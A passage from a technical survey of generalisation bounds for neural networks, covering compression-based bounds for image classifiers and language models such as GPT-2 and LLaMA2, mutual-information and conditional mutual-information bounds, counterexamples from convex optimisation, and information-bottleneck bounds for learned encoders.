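Lotfi and colleagues also used the bounds to test explanations of generalisation. When they shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the bound was 100% whatever the length of w. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks, which exploit the layout of an image, lost their advantage over fully connected ones. Training on all the data at once, without the random batches of stochastic gradient descent, gave almost the same bounds (11.2% against 11.6% on MNIST). This suggests that short descriptions do not depend on the noise in training. It is a problem for Shwartz-Ziv's defence of the input-compression bound only if compression of the model and compression of the input occur together.

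A prior based on part of the training data gives much lower bounds. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the CIFAR-10 training set, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound on the rest, which gave 16.6%. The best bounds of this kind came from leaving the network unchanged after the first stage of training. The calculation is then the same as testing a finished network on held-out images, and it does not explain why the first stage worked.

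In practice, larger networks usually generalise better, but under this method they had slightly longer descriptions and slightly worse bounds.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −log₂ p in bits per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A generalisation bound is difficult to prove here because the tokens in a document depend on one another and the loss has no upper limit, since p can be arbitrarily close to zero.

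Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the dependence by counting each whole document as one example. For the unlimited loss they used prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss then stays within a range of

Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

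With α = 0.01 and 50,000 tokens, Δ is about 22 bits. The bound on the gap is Δ times the square-root expression for code length, with a small extra term for recording the code's length.

They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, using SubLoRA, which restricts the change in each chosen weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices and then restricts those to a random subspace as before. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The model was much worse than the same architecture trained normally. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. For the normally trained model, the bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

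Lotfi and colleagues concluded that larger models get better bounds, but their evidence is thin. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits lower than the smallest model's. All four had slightly worse bounds than the smallest model on how often the right token is missing from the top 100 guesses. However, they tuned the settings thoroughly only for the smallest model, so the larger ones may have more room to improve.

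#### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treat tokens, rather than documents, as the data points. At each position in the text, they compare the model's actual loss with its expected loss given everything that came before. Given the preceding text, each difference has an expected value of zero. The running sums of these differences therefore form a martingale, so an inequality much like Hoeffding's applies even though the tokens are dependent.

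With enough tokens, a model no longer needs extreme compression. Lotfi and colleagues took public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models that store each weight in about two bits, and evaluated them on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

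Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most likely guess is wrong. Seven billion weights at two bits each make 14 billion bits, so the square-root term is about 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points of top-1 error. For 70 billion weights, it is about 20 percentage points. The largest model fits the text best, but its larger square-root term more than cancels that advantage.

The token-level guarantee also covers only the average loss if someone kept every context in the dataset and drew a new next token for each. It does not cover new contexts, which are what a user supplies. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the ones it saw. They also estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak support, since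 any measure that improves steadily with model size would correlate well with accuracy in such a comparison.

#### Letting the data grow with the model

In the LLaMA2 comparison, the code length grows while the amount of text stays fixed. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) increases both together, following the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. This keeps the number of parameters per token constant. If every parameter also took the same number of bits, K/n would be constant too, and a larger model would gain nothing from the square-root term.

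Finzi and colleagues find that the variance of the loss falls as models grow, and they use a new martingale inequality to include it in the bound. Quantisation also introduces less error in larger models. From these two trends, they conclude that the generalisation gap should shrink with scale, and they derive a scaling law for it.

### Which network does the bound cover?

| Work | Network that the bound covers |
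|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | A randomised network, with new weights for every prediction |
| Arora and colleagues | A compressed copy |
| Zhou and colleagues, MNIST and MobileNet | A pruned and quantised copy with random noise on its weights |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | A quantised network trained in a random subspace |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA and quantised, with smoothed predictions |
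| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Quantised public models, with smoothed predictions |

The table does not include the full-precision network that ordinary training produces, so critics can object that these bounds concern a model nobody deploys. The objection holds even though the copy agrees with the original on the training set, because two networks can give the same answer on every training image and different answers everywhere else. Ruling this out for the original is the problem the bound was meant to solve. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the compressed copy, and point out that PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks have the same limitation.

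One response is to extend the bounds to the original network. Arora and colleagues suggested proving that noise stability on the training data carries over to all inputs, but left this for later work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) developed a general framework that extends their bounds to the original network, and *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) had the same goal. This answers the objection in principle, but it does not give a useful bound for VGG-19, because the bounds it extends were already far too large.

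We can also measure how often the compressed and original networks disagree. If the compressed network has a true error of at most 12% and gives a different answer from the original on 3% of new inputs, the original's error is at most 15%. Estimating the disagreement rate requires new inputs but no labels. For GPT-2 small this would not help much, because the compressed and original models perform so differently.

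The objection is also weaker for models that people use in compressed form. SqueezeNet's designers compressed the image classifier to 0.47 MiB, and Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound of 98.6% for it without adding noise or retraining. The two-bit LLaMA2 models are also public and produce fluent text. Their bounds still require smoothed predictions, but smoothing changes a model far less than SubLoRA does.

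Finally, defenders can say that the purpose is to explain generalisation, since a test set can certify a particular network. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, disputes this defence for the 2022 bounds. It argues that they are tight partly because they allow a large training error in the compressed network, and so may measure the quality of the compression scheme. The CIFAR-10 result supports this. A description of 1.2 KB allows a gap of about 26 points, so a bound of 58.2% implies that the compressed network gets roughly a third of its training images wrong, whereas ordinary networks fit nearly all of them. *Position* also reports that the divergence term hardly changes as the training set grows, in which case the bound is still valid but falls with n only because n is in the denominator. The compressed networks show that part of what a network learns from images or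 text has a very short description. They do not explain the accuracy lost in compression, which is a large part of the total on CIFAR-10 and for GPT-2 small.

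## The case for limiting what training takes from the sample

A network can have a very long description and still generalise if little of that description comes from the training data. Suppose someone picks ten million random weights before seeing any examples. Writing the weights down takes 320 million bits, yet the network's error on the sample is a fair estimate of its true error, because the sample had no influence on the weights. A third family of bounds therefore depends on how much information the trained weights W contain about the training sample S, not on the total length of the description. The idea is that a network can do better on its training examples than on new ones only if its weights contain some information about those examples.

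### The bound on I(S;W)

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended earlier work by Russo and Zou and used the mutual information I(S;W) to measure the trace that the training sample S leaves in the final weights W. I(S;W) is how much someone who sees only the final weights learns about the sample, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, each with a fresh sample and a fresh training run.

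The bound requires the loss to be σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A loss between 0 and 1 always satisfies this with σ = 1/2. For n independent training examples,

expected gap ≤ √( 2σ² I(S;W) / n )

with the information in nats. If the weights reveal 100 nats about a sample of 1,000 examples, the bound is √(2 × 0.25 × 100 / 1000), or about 22 percentage points. It reaches 50 points at 500 nats, which is about 0.7 bits per training example.

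The proof compares two ways of testing a trained network. If we test it on its own sample, the average loss is the training loss. If we test it on an unrelated sample of the same size, the expected average is the true loss. Let D be the true loss minus the average loss on the sample in question. D has mean zero in the unrelated case, and its mean is the expected gap g when the sample is the network's own. I(S;W) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two cases, and a standard inequality for this divergence gives, for every number t,

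I(S;W) ≥ tg − t²σ²/2n

The right-hand side is largest at t = ng/σ², where it equals ng²/2σ². Solving for g gives the bound.

Both earlier kinds of compression also limit I(S;W). With k possible classifiers, I(S;W) is at most log k, which gives the finite-class bound without its confidence term. A short description of the model keeps I(S;W) small because the weights cannot contain more information about the sample than their description does. Like the description-length bound, this bound passes the random-label check. If a network fits n random two-class labels perfectly, anyone with the weights and the training images can read off every label, so I(S;W) is at least n bits and the bound is vacuous.

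The guarantee holds only on average over samples and training runs. Xu and Raginsky also prove a version that holds with a chosen probability, but it is much weaker. With the same 100 nats, their formula requires about 80,000 examples, not 1,000, to keep the gap within 22 points 95% of the time.

They also used the bound to design training methods. Adding a penalty on I(S;W) to the training loss leads, after a simplification, to the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights at random, favouring those with low training loss. Adding noise during training also limits the information. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers had obtained non-vacuous bounds on deep networks for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise.

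### I(S;W) and I(X;Z) are different quantities

The input-compression bound uses I(X;Z), which has a similar name but measures something else. To define I(X;Z), we hold one network fixed and ask what its representation reveals about a single random input. To define I(S;W), we vary the whole training sample and ask what the resulting weights reveal about it. Either can be large while the other is small:

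| Network | I(X;Z) | I(S;W) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed before seeing data; Z is a copy of the input | All the information in the input | 0 |
| Fits 1,000 random two-class labels; Z is the predicted label | At most 1 bit | At least 1,000 bits |

A small value for one kind of information is therefore no evidence about the other. A later bound for learned encoders adds the two.

### Why the information is often infinite

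I(S;W) is infinite for many ordinary algorithms. If training is deterministic, the sample fixes the weights, so I(S;W) equals the entropy of the weights, which is infinite when the weights can take a continuous range of values. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that outputs the mean of its data. The mean of many measurements is a reliable estimate, but its endless decimal digits carry infinite information about the measurements.

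Threshold classifiers, which label a number positive if it is at least t, have VC dimension 1, so they generalise from few examples. A natural algorithm sets t equal to the smallest positive training example, which reveals that example exactly. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) cites a proof by Livni and Moran that any learner of thresholds must reveal an unbounded amount of information about its training sample. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that neural networks can contain threshold functions, so the difficulty extends to them. I(S;W) can also diverge in infinitely wide networks.

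Computers store weights in finitely many bits, so the weights can hold only a finite amount of information about the training sample, but the resulting limit is about as loose as the one from counting parameters.

### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou explain that I(S;W), the mutual information between the sample and the algorithm's output, can be infinite because a single continuous data point can contain infinite information. An algorithm that reveals one example out of a thousand has infinite I(S;W), even though it can hardly overfit much. They instead measure how much the output reveals about which of two candidates was in the sample, which is at most one bit for each pair.

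Formally, they draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. A fair coin Uᵢ decides which member of pair i goes into the training set, and the other member, the ghost, stays out. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the amount that the trained weights reveal about the n coin tosses to someone who can see all 2n candidates:

CMI = I(W;U | all 2n candidates)

It lies between 0 and n bits. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with CMI in nats,

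expected gap ≤ √( 2 CMI / n )

This solves the problem for the threshold algorithm, whose output depends on just one training example. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that an algorithm whose output depends on only k selected examples has a CMI of at most k log(2n). With k = 1 and n = 1,000, the CMI is at most 7.6 nats, and the generalisation bound is about 12 points.

However, when coin tosses select 1,000 real-valued measurements from 2,000 candidates, almost certainly only one of the 2^1000 possible selections has exactly the observed mean, so the mean reveals every toss. CMI is then 1,000 bits, its maximum, and the bound is a vacuous 118 percentage points. The exact weights of a deterministic neural network can reveal the selection in the same way.

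*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) connects the two frameworks by varying the number m of held-out candidates. As m tends to infinity, its bound closes the gap between the CMI bounds and those based on I(S;W).

### Predictions and losses instead of weights

The generalisation gap depends on the weights only through the losses they produce, so later bounds measure information in quantities closer to the loss. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) uses the network's predictions on the candidates. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (2022) uses the losses on the candidates. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair. By the data processing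 inequality, no step can increase the information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives this as the reason the prediction-based bound is looser than the loss-based one.

For a classifier that fits its training set perfectly, we can calculate the information in the loss differences by hand. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and the test error is 5%. In 95% of pairs, the network gets both candidates right, so the difference is zero and reveals nothing about the coin toss. In the other 5%, it gets only the ghost wrong, so the difference reveals the coin toss. The information is therefore 0.05 bits per pair. Wang and Mao's bound averages √(2I) over the pairs, with I in nats. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, gives a version that also multiplies I by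 the average squared loss difference, which is 0.05 here.

| | True labels | Random two-class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 points | 50 points |
| Information per pair | 0.05 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Wang and Mao's bound | 26 points | 83 points |
| Yueksel's version | 5.9 points | 59 points |

Experiments on real networks also favour these versions. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* describes some of its bounds as "numerically accurate for several deep learning scenarios". They remained accurate with random labels and across different network widths, depths and learning rates. Wang and Mao report that their bounds are tighter than all earlier information-theoretic bounds in the same paired setting.

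In the worked example, the information per pair, 0.05 bits, is just the test error of 5% in other units. Haghifam and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, which equates the true error of a perfectly fitting classifier with a mutual information. Measuring the information requires knowing how the network performs on the ghosts, which are held-out examples. Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, object that this extra data could be used to estimate the test error directly. They add that the prediction-based bounds are easy to compute but do not help with choosing an architecture. The 2022 paper, by contrast, suggests that its bounds may be powerful enough to guide network design. Accurate values on trained networks are weak evidence for this, since a test set would also provide them.

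### Sliced mutual information

A generalisation bound based on I(S;W), the mutual information between the training sample S and the learned weights W, does not need ghost samples, but estimating I(S;W) for a large network is practically impossible. Each observation of W requires a complete training run, and the number of observations needed generally grows exponentially with the number of weights. Nadjahi and colleagues also cite a proof that no method can reliably estimate a large mutual information, such as hundreds of bits, from a limited number of observations.

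Their solution is to train in a random subspace, much as Lotfi and colleagues did for their compression bounds. The network's weights are ΘW′, where Θ is the fixed random matrix and W′ is the short trained vector of d numbers. For a loss with the same σ whatever the matrix,

expected gap ≤ average over Θ of √( 2σ² I(W′;S | this Θ) / n )

This bound is never looser than Xu and Raginsky's bound for the same network, and its information term now involves d numbers instead of millions. The bound is closely related to sliced mutual information, which projects high-dimensional variables onto random subspaces of dimension k before measuring their dependence. How quickly estimates of sliced mutual information improve with more data depends on k but not on the original dimension.

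Nadjahi and colleagues cite experiments in which d could often be a hundred times smaller than the number of weights with little loss of performance. They also extend the bound to networks whose weights lie only near a random subspace, by adding a term for the resulting change in loss. They train these networks with a penalty that keeps the weights close to the subspace. They compute non-vacuous bounds for several neural networks, which they say had not been possible with bounds on I(S;W). They acknowledge that their bounds are still looser than those from methods with access to additional data.

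### Problems where learning succeeds and the bounds fail

A large I(S;W) or CMI does not mean that a model overfits, because the information may have almost no effect on the loss. The clearest cases come from stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is a convex function of the parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In the cases below, the parameters also stay within a ball of fixed radius, and the loss cannot change abruptly as they change.

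Haghifam and colleagues built a problem in which gradient descent does not overfit, but the learned parameters reveal which examples it was trained on. Each example is a string of random 0s and 1s, long enough that some positions happen to be 0 in every training example. Gradient descent gives the parameters at those positions a recognisable value. An observer can then identify the training example in each pair of candidates, because it has a 0 at every such position and the ghost almost certainly does not. CMI is therefore proportional to n, and the bound stays constant as n grows. The true gap falls as 1/√n, because all the parameters end up so close to zero that they barely affect the loss.

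Adding Gaussian noise to the final parameters does not fix the bound. Across so many parameters, enough noise to hide the pattern changes the loss by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. However, the construction is extreme, because its dimension grows exponentially with the sample size, reaching about 2 × 10³⁴ for 100 examples.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the problem extends beyond gradient descent. For some convex problems, every learner that comes within ε of the best possible loss has a CMI of order 1/ε² on some data distribution. The most sample-efficient learners need only about 1/ε² examples, so their weights reveal a constant fraction of a bit about each one, and the CMI bound is again constant. They also designed an adversary that uses the trained parameters to identify a constant fraction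 of the training examples, while rarely mistaking a new example for a training example.

Suppose a learner outputs the average of its n training examples. In a space of many dimensions, random examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so each adds 1/n of its length to the average in a direction that hardly any other example shares. An observer can therefore test whether a particular example was in the sample, even though its contribution is so small that removing it would barely change the loss.

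Bounds based on loss differences can fail too. Yueksel's preprint, whose main results have computer-checked proofs, covers linear predictors with at least a constant multiple of n dimensions, a much less extreme setting than Haghifam and colleagues' construction. In this setting, for every accurate learner there is a distribution on which the loss differences reveal a number of bits proportional to n. In experiments with 64 dimensions per example and 50 to 3,000 examples, they revealed an estimated 0.9 bits or so per pair. For the averaging learner, Wang and Mao's bound was between 128 and 6,290 times the true gap.

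Yueksel traces this failure to the scale of the losses. The bound multiplies the information by the full range of possible loss differences, although the typical difference is far smaller. Replacing the range with the typical size of the difference gives the bound the right order. But this typical size also bounds the gap without the information term, and for the averaging learner that bound was only 12–13% too high, so the information adds nothing to the explanation in this case.

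### The reply by lossy compression

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) argue in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that the counterexamples of Attias and colleagues do not reveal an inherent limit of CMI. They see I(S;W) and CMI as measures of how far one can compress a learning algorithm without loss, and they consider lossless compression the wrong standard for continuous weights. Storing a real-valued weight exactly needs infinitely many digits, but a model with rounded weights may generalise in nearly the same way.

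They project the trained weights onto a few random directions, add noise, and map the result back to the original space. The bound then has two parts:

expected gap of the original ≤ CMI term for the rough copy + average difference between the two gaps

For the convex problem of Attias and colleagues, projecting onto a single random direction is enough. Suppose the parameters and the examples all have length at most 1. Sefidgaran and colleagues clip the projection to the range from about −1 to 1 and add noise. If the noise is uniform over the same range, the result lies between −2 and 2 and contains at most one bit of information about the whole selection, however large n is. With the constants in their conference slides, the CMI term is then at most 4.7/√n and the difference between the gaps is at most 3/√n. The published theorem gives a bound of 8/√n for every learning algorithm and data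 distribution in this problem.

This bound covers the original model, unlike most of the model-compression bounds, because its second term accounts for the difference between the original and the copy. Sefidgaran and colleagues also show that a rough copy with a similar gap need not memorise. They use about log n random directions to obtain a copy from which no adversary can identify a substantial share of the training set more reliably than by guessing. This does not contradict the memorisation theorem of Attias and colleagues, which requires the parameters to stay within a fixed ball, because the copy's parameters can be enormous.

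The reply restores the right rate but explains little new about these problems. Yueksel notes that a classical argument, which uses no information about the algorithm, already limits the gap of every linear predictor of this kind to 4/√n, half of 8/√n, when the loss has slope at most 1. For a broader class of problems, which need not be convex, Sefidgaran and colleagues' bound falls only as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many examples. The bound's value for deep networks depends on finding a rough copy that reveals little about the sample and has nearly the same gap. The same practical problem limits the model-compression bounds.

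## Does the input-compression bound hold when the representation is learned?

The derivation of the input-compression bound has two weak points. It counts 2^I(X;Z) clusters, which is right only if the clusters are about equally likely, and it assumes the encoder was fixed before the data were seen. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) examines both. It proves a bound that has a much larger exponent than Tishby's and holds for fixed encoders, and gives a counterexample for learned ones.

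### A proven bound for fixed features

Their theorem covers two-class tasks in which the input X takes discrete values and has entropy H(X). For any learning algorithm, the gap is smaller than ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples N satisfies

N ≥ ( 2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

The layers after a fixed encoder form a classifier whose input is Z, so the theorem applies to them with H(Z) in place of H(X). If the encoder is deterministic, H(Z) equals I(X;Z). Solving Tishby's formula for N then gives nearly the same expression as the theorem, except that its main term is 2^I(X;Z), while the theorem's exponent is 6/ε times larger.

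The proof divides inputs into common and rare ones. The entropy H is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is an input's probability. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so log₂(1/p) exceeds H/ε with probability at most ε. The inputs for which it does are the rare ones. Each common input has a probability of at least 2^(−H/ε), so there are at most 2^(H/ε) of them. Two classifiers that agree on all the common inputs differ in error by at most ε, so the finite-class bound can be applied by counting only the labellings of the common inputs. The factor of 6 comes from splitting ε among three approximations and including a safety factor of two.

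The theorem requires impractically large samples. For a representation with 7.75 bits of entropy and a generalisation gap of 33 percentage points, Tishby's formula requires 1,000 examples, whereas the theorem requires about 2^144. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues accept that their bound is trivial for many real problems, but suggest it could still be used to compare problems that differ only in entropy.

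### Why the 1/ε cannot be removed

A better proof could not remove the 1/ε from the exponent. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that some inputs with entropy H cannot be learned to within an error of ε from fewer than 2^((H−1)/ε) examples. With H = 2 bits and ε = 0.01, this is 2^100, or about 10^30 examples. Tishby's formula treats 2 bits as four clusters and requires only 35,000 examples at 95% confidence. (The theorem's own requirement is more than 2^1200, so the upper and lower limits agree on the form of the exponent but not on its size.)

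The difficult cases have one very common input and a huge number of rare ones. Suppose one input has probability 98.5%, and 2^126 others share the remaining 1.5% equally. The entropy is only about 2 bits, because the rare inputs occur too seldom to add much to the average. A learner that gets every unseen rare input wrong has to see at least a third of the rare inputs to reduce its error to 1%, which takes more than 2^124 examples.

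The same problem occurs with ordinary sample sizes. Suppose one input has a probability of 93.2% and 2^24 others (about 17 million), each with a random label, share the remaining 6.8%. The entropy is again about 2 bits. A learner with a million examples sees about 68,000 rare inputs and memorises their labels, but it has to guess on nearly all the others. Its training error is zero and its test error is about 3.4%, while Tishby's formula limits the gap between them to 0.19 percentage points.

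### Where the typical-set count goes wrong

Tishby's count of about 2^H(X) typical images relies on the law of large numbers. If an image consists of L independent patches, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the whole image, is a sum of L terms. When L is large, this sum differs from its average, H(X), by only a small fraction of H(X). Since H(X) is proportional to L, the approximation becomes reliable only as the entropy goes to infinity. But the bound is useful only if the entropy is at most about log₂ N, which Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues estimate is 30 bits or less for almost all datasets.

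Dividing a low-entropy input into many parts does not help. One of their examples is a string of 2^30 binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 2^(−30), so its entropy is about 31 bits. The 2^30 strings with exactly one 1 are typical, but together they occur only 37% of the time. The string contains two or more 1s 26% of the time, and about 2^59 strings have exactly two. Independence improves slightly on Markov's inequality by replacing ε with 1 − e^(−ε), but at ε = 0.01 this lowers the limit only to 0.00995.

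The count can still fail when the images have high entropy but their representation does not. Typicality then applies to the images, but a fixed encoder can divide equally likely images very unequally. If it sends 93.2% of them to one cluster and spreads the rest over 17 million clusters, the result is the same as in the previous example.

### A learned encoder that memorises

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give a simpler counterexample for learned encoders, in which the encoder maps each training input to its label. On the training sample, this representation keeps only 1 bit about the input and all the information about the label, so it is an ideal solution to the information bottleneck problem. But the objective doesn't determine what the encoder does with other inputs, so its test error can be large.

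A small version is easy to check by hand. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and the task is to tell odd from even. The training set has ten even numbers and these ten odd ones: 7, 45, 121, 263, 389, 447, 601, 689, 833 and 915. Training produces an encoder that outputs 1 for these ten numbers and 0 for every other number. The next layer answers "odd" for 1 and "even" for 0.

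The network gets all 20 training answers right. Among the 1,000 possible inputs, it is right about the 500 even numbers and the ten odd numbers on its list, and wrong about the other 490 odd numbers. The representation is 1 for only 1% of inputs, so it keeps 0.08 bits about the input. An encoder that had learned the real rule would keep 1 bit.

| Encoder | I(X;Z) | Training error | Test error | Limit on the gap from the formula |
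|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 1 bit | 0% | 0% | 35 points |
| Memorised list | 0.08 bits | 0% | 49% | 32 points |

The formula gives the memorising encoder the better bound, even though that encoder's gap is 49 points. The same thing happens with any 20 training numbers, so it can't be put down to the unlucky samples that the 5% failure probability allows for. With 1,000 training numbers drawn from the first million, the formula's limit falls to 4.5 points, but the gap is still about 50 points.

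The proof fails here because it counts labellings only after training has chosen the clusters. There are four ways to label two clusters, but training could have produced any of the 2^1000 ways to divide the numbers into two groups, and the finite-class bound has to count all of them.

Older guarantees for the information bottleneck cover learned encoders, but they need very large samples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues trace this to a constant in the results of Shamir and colleagues (2010) and Vera and colleagues (2018). The constant is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input, and the required sample size grows with the constant's square. In the example p is 1/1,000, so these guarantees need more than a million examples, enough for the learner to see each number about a thousand times.

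Networks have the capacity to learn such encoders, since those trained by Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels, but the counterexample does not show that ordinary training finds them when the labels follow a real pattern. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning the encoder without labels, which would exclude the one in the counterexample, but they leave the analysis to later work.

### Adding what the encoder took from the sample

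Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, call the original formula a conjecture and offer two theorems to replace it. For an encoder fixed independently of the n training examples, they prove that, with high probability,

gap ≤ G₃ √( (I(X;Z|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n ) + G₁ / √n

and they summarise the right-hand side as growing roughly like √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n). The quantities G₁, G₂ and G₃ are supposed to grow at most logarithmically with n.

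I(X;Z|Y) is the information that the representation keeps about the input beyond what the label gives, and it equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). In the earlier example of four cat and dog images, an encoder that groups them by animal keeps 1 bit about the image, but that bit is the label, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. An encoder that keeps all four images apart keeps 1 bit beyond the label. I(X;Z|Y) is a better target for compression than I(X;Z), because I(X;Z) cannot reach zero if the representation is useful for predicting the label.

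The information also appears directly under the square root, not as an exponent. If all the constants were 1, a representation with 7.75 superfluous bits would have a bound of about 9 points with 1,000 examples, compared with 33 from the original formula. Kawaguchi and colleagues achieve this by limiting how far the share of training examples in each cluster can differ from the cluster's true probability, instead of counting labellings. This limit involves the logarithm of the number of clusters. The drawback is that the result is multiplied by G₃.

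The theorem for learned encoders adds a second kind of information. Write φ for the encoder and S for the training sample. The main term becomes

√( (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n )

where I(φ;S) is what the encoder's weights reveal about the sample. The proof collects the encoders that training is likely to produce, roughly 2^I(φ;S) of them, applies the fixed-encoder theorem to each, and combines the results with the union bound. An encoder trained on separate data and then frozen has I(φ;S) = 0, so the theorem also suits transfer learning, in which a network pretrained on one dataset supplies features for another task.

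The extra term accounts for the odd-and-even counterexample. The encoder in that example reveals which odd numbers were in the training set, which amounts to about 70 bits for 20 examples. The ratio under the square root is then about 3.5, so the bound is vacuous and the 49-point gap does not contradict it.

The bound can be computed at any layer, and the lowest result is used. Using a deeper layer usually lowers I(X;Z|Y) but raises I(φ;S), because the encoder includes more trained weights. At the output layer, the encoder is the whole network, and the only term left in the bound is the information in the weights, as in the bounds of Xu and Raginsky.

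### Experiments on the combined measure

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the sum of the two terms predicts the gap better than either term does alone. They trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size and random seed, and using five different training sets of 15,000 images. They then computed Kendall's τ between each measure and the gap:

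| Measure | τ with the gap in loss | τ with the gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z\|Y), lowest layer value | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), average over layers | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Information in all the weights about the sample | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Sum of both terms, lowest layer value | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sum of both terms, last hidden layer | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Training error | −0.57 | −0.54 |

The sum does best, but only slightly better than the average of I(X;Z|Y). Training error, which takes no extra work to measure, ranks the networks by generalisation gap almost as well, but in reverse, since networks with lower training error tend to have larger gaps. Kawaguchi and colleagues also report that the networks' results clustered mostly by batch size and weight decay, so a high τ may largely reflect these two settings.

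The sizes of the terms are a more serious problem. For the network with the lowest test loss, the estimates were:

| Layer | I(X;Z\|Y) | I(φ;S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 57,783 | 0 | 57,783 |
| After the first convolution | 17,790 | 3,714 | 21,504 |
| Last hidden layer | 5,330 | 5.82 million | 5.83 million |

With 15,000 examples, even the lowest sum gives a square root of about 1, or 100 percentage points, before multiplying by G₃. These are upper estimates, and the true information may be much lower, but the experiment tests only how well the measure ranks networks. The lowest sum occurs just after the first convolution, where I(X;Z|Y) is more than three times its value at the last hidden layer. Tishby's account focuses on the last hidden layer, where the encoder took about a thousand times as much information from the sample as the representation keeps about the input.

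In a smaller experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues held the estimated I(X;Z) roughly constant during training, so that differences in the gap would come mostly from other factors. They trained 216 small networks to sort points in the plane into five classes, with 50 training points each, and discarded 36 that fitted the training data poorly. The Pearson correlation (a measure of linear association from −1 to 1) between I(X;Z|Y) and the gap in loss was 0.38. Adding the encoder's information about the sample raised it to 0.41, but only after they rescaled that term to have the same average as the other. Without rescaling, the correlation was 0.02. The theorem adds the two terms without rescaling, so these results support the general idea more than the formula.

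On FashionMNIST the combination was clearly better, with a τ of 0.43 compared with 0.23 for I(X;Z|Y) alone and 0.27 for the encoder's information about the sample alone, again after rescaling. On MNIST, combining them made almost no difference.

In another experiment relevant to the counterexample, I(X;Z) had a τ of 0.22 with the gap when training did not penalise it. Adding a penalty on I(X;Z) reduced τ to −0.04, and including the encoder's term raised it only to 0.05. A low I(X;Z) may therefore be a poor sign of generalisation in networks trained specifically to lower it.

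### Objections to the repaired bound

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, dispute that the new theorems show what Kawaguchi and colleagues claim. (Sefidgaran and Zaidi also worked on the lossy-compression reply described in the previous section.)

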